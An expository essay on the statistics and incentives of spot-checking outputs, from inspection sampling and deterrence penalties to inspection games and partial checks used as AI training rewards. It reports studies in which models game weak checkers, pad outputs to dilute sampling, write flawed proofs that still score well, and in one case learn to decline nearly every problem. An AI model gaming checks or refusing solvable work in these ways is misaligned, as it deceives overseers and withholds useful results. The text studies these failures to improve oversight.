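Shortening the output makes a full reading cheaper. If an author presents the same result in 200 segments instead of 400, with the same 30% chance of an error, a full reading costs $4,000. At 150 segments it costs $3,000, which is just worth paying even if the loss is only $10,000. But this works only if the author cuts material that was unlikely to contain the error. If halving the length also halves the chance of an error, each segment is as likely to be bad as before, and the best choice doesn't change. Dense writing may also make each segment slower to check.

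Deming (1971), in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, advised managers to question the conditions behind this kind of calculation, and perhaps to "use some dynamite and alter the conditions". In one factory, a statistician calculated that the best workload was 60 items per inspector per day, which would have required more inspectors than the factory could find or house. He suggested better supervision and some physical changes, and the best workload then tripled.

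### Many outputs from one producer

Suppose a producer writes 100 outputs of 400 segments each, and each output has a 30% chance of containing one decisive error. A reviewer checks 40 random segments of each output. The chance of finding an error in any one output is 30% × 10%, or 3%, so the chance of finding at least one error across all 100 is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. But about 30 of the outputs contain an error, and the reviewer misses about 27 of those errors.

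The checks will therefore probably reveal that the producer makes decisive errors, but they don't certify any single output, and they give only a rough idea of how unreliable the producer is. If the reviewer finds errors in three outputs, the best estimate is that 30% of all outputs are flawed, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 85%. If the reviewer finds none, as many as 29% could still be flawed.

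One finding is also weak evidence that a producer is worse than its competitors. If only 5% of a producer's outputs were flawed, the reviewer would still find at least one error in 100 outputs 39% of the time. Three or more findings are much stronger evidence, since they would occur 58% of the time if 30% of the producer's outputs were flawed and 1.4% of the time if 5% were.

The reviewer could spend the same effort reading ten randomly chosen outputs in full.

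| How the reviewer reads 4,000 segments | Average findings, one error per flawed output | Chance of at least one | Average findings, ten errors per flawed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 segments from each of 100 outputs | 3 | 95% | 20 |
| All of 10 outputs | 3 | 97% | 3 |

If each flawed output has only one error, reading ten outputs in full is slightly better than reading a little of every output, and it also lets the reviewer certify any of the ten in which they find nothing. If errors come in groups, reading a little of every output is much better.

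### Deterring carelessness

Suppose an author saves an amount *g* by skipping a final round of checking, which leaves one decisive error in the output. If a reviewer who reads *n* segments finds the error, the author pays a penalty *F*. The expected penalty is *Fn*/*N*, so carelessness doesn't pay if

*F* > *g* × *N*/*n*.

If carelessness leaves one error, a 10% check deters it only when the penalty is more than ten times what the author saves by being careless. If carelessness leaves ten errors, the check catches at least one of them 65.6% of the time, so a penalty of just over 1.5 times the saving is enough.

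Authors can't always pay such penalties. If the largest penalty a reviewer can impose is four times what an author saves by being careless, the reviewer must read more than 100 of the 400 segments to deter carelessness. Heavy penalties also fall on careful authors when the reviewer raises a false alarm.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) uses the same threshold for people who might game a scoring system. It assumes that the inspector commits to an audit rate that the people being audited know. If they don't know the rate, they respond to what they believe it is, so underestimating it makes the audit less of a deterrent. The reviewer should therefore announce the sampling fraction in advance, but not which segments will be sampled.

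Repeated audits make a producer with a persistent bad habit more likely to be caught. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 data-protection controls and spots 80% of the deficiencies in those 8, so a given deficiency has a 32% chance of being found in one audit. If the company doesn't fix it, the chance over three yearly audits is 1 − (1 − 0.32)³, or about 69%.

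Deterrence can justify a partial check that costs more than it saves by catching errors. Suppose 30% of outputs contain a single error, which causes a $10,000 loss. The expected cost per output is $3,000 without a check and $3,500 with a check of 40 segments. The check still pays for itself if the prospect of it makes authors careful enough to reduce the share of flawed outputs to about 24%.

### When the reviewer has no reason to keep checking

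If deterrence works, nearly every output is sound, so a reviewer who considers only the next output has no reason to read it. Once the reviewer stops reading, the producer again has an incentive to be careless. Game theorists call this kind of problem an *inspection game*.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse such a game between an AI "solver", which may give a persuasive but wrong answer, and an "auditor", which may pay to check it. Neither can settle on always doing the same thing, because the other would then take advantage of it. In equilibrium, both choose at random:

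- The auditor checks with probability equal to the solver's gain from cheating divided by the gap between its reward for a good answer and its punishment for a bad one.
- The solver behaves well with probability (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *d*), where *a* is the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer, *b* is the cost of an audit and *d* is the cost of a false alarm.

The solver's punishment affects only the auditor's probability of checking. If the punishment becomes harsher, the auditor checks less often, and the solver cheats as often as before.

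The same thing can happen to a reviewer who reads outputs in full or not at all. If a missed flaw costs $40,000 and a full reading costs $8,000, reading is worthwhile only if more than 20% of outputs are flawed. In equilibrium, 20% of outputs are therefore flawed, whatever the penalty. Cheaper reading would reduce that share. So would a journal or company rule that requires checking a fixed share of outputs, even when each check costs more than it saves.

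Agarwal and colleagues change the rewards during training so that neither AI can settle into exploiting the other. They tested this on programming problems with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and cut hallucinations by 52% compared with their best alternative. When they trained the solver without an auditor, it learned to decline nearly every problem.

### Spot checks as a training reward

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning. The model writes outputs, a checker scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a model writes proofs of 400 segments each, and earns 1 point if a check of 40 random segments finds no error and 0 otherwise. A sound proof always earns 1 point, while a proof with a fatal error in one segment earns 0.9 points on average.

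If the model could write either proof equally easily, training would slowly favour the sound one. The main danger is with problems the model can't solve. If admitting failure earns nothing and a flawed proof earns 0.9 points on average, training will teach the model to write the flawed proof. To prevent this, the penalty for a detected error has to be more than 9 points, because a penalty of exactly 9 only reduces the flawed proof's average score to zero (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0).

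A larger penalty doesn't make errors easier to find. If the model writes eight proofs of the same theorem and each has one fatal error, the check misses all eight errors 43% of the time. All eight proofs then receive full marks, so the training signal doesn't reflect any of the errors.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether frequent mild penalties work better than rare severe ones. A simple version of Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime predicts that they deter equally if the probability of a fine times its size is the same. The researchers trained a small model on the scores of a flawed AI grader and randomly audited some of the model's answers with better graders. An audited answer received the better graders' score, minus a fine if the flawed grader had overrated it by too much.

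They then had AI judges compare the trained model's answers with those it gave before this training. Without audits, the judges preferred the new answers 66.6% of the time. Auditing 2% of answers with a fine of 50 raised this only to 67.2%, while auditing 20% with a fine of 5 raised it to 71.4%. One likely reason for the difference is that a rare, very large fine lets a few answers dominate each training step. Ten times as many audits gave about eight times the improvement, so each point of improvement took more audits.

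Wang and colleagues also tried auditing only the answers that the flawed grader scored much higher than another grader did. Random audits gave about the same improvement per audit. The model may have learned to keep its answers just below the threshold that triggered a targeted audit, but the difference from random audits was not statistically clear.

A check that always looks in the same place is much easier to exploit. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong earlier. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

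Moya and colleagues then fully checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to steer the training away from the errors they found. This raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%, close to the 97.2% they reached by checking every accepted answer. A partial check can work this well in training because an error found in one answer changes how the model writes all the others. Moya and colleagues also proved that a developer can't tell from the original checker's verdicts alone whether it is accepting wrong answers, however many verdicts the developer collects.

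A model can also gain by writing more. If it pads the flawed proof to 800 segments and the reviewer still checks 40, its expected reward rises from 0.9 to 0.95 points. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports a similar effect in a model rewarded partly for the average correctness of its steps. The model learned to split simple operations into many needless steps, and its accuracy on mathematics tests was lower than under any other reward scheme compared.

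Imperfect checks don't always harm training much. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial questions, using AI graders that varied widely in price. With one cheap grader, Gemma 4 26B, results averaged one point below those from the best grader in each comparison, and it cost 98.8% less than the top models used as reference graders. But training with a very weak grader left the smallest model performing well below where it had started.

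Answers in these tasks earn credit on several criteria, so one wrong judgement usually changes the score only a little. In a proof, missing one error means that a flawed proof is judged correct. The results are therefore good evidence for using low-effort checks on survey-like outputs, but weak evidence for using them on proofs.
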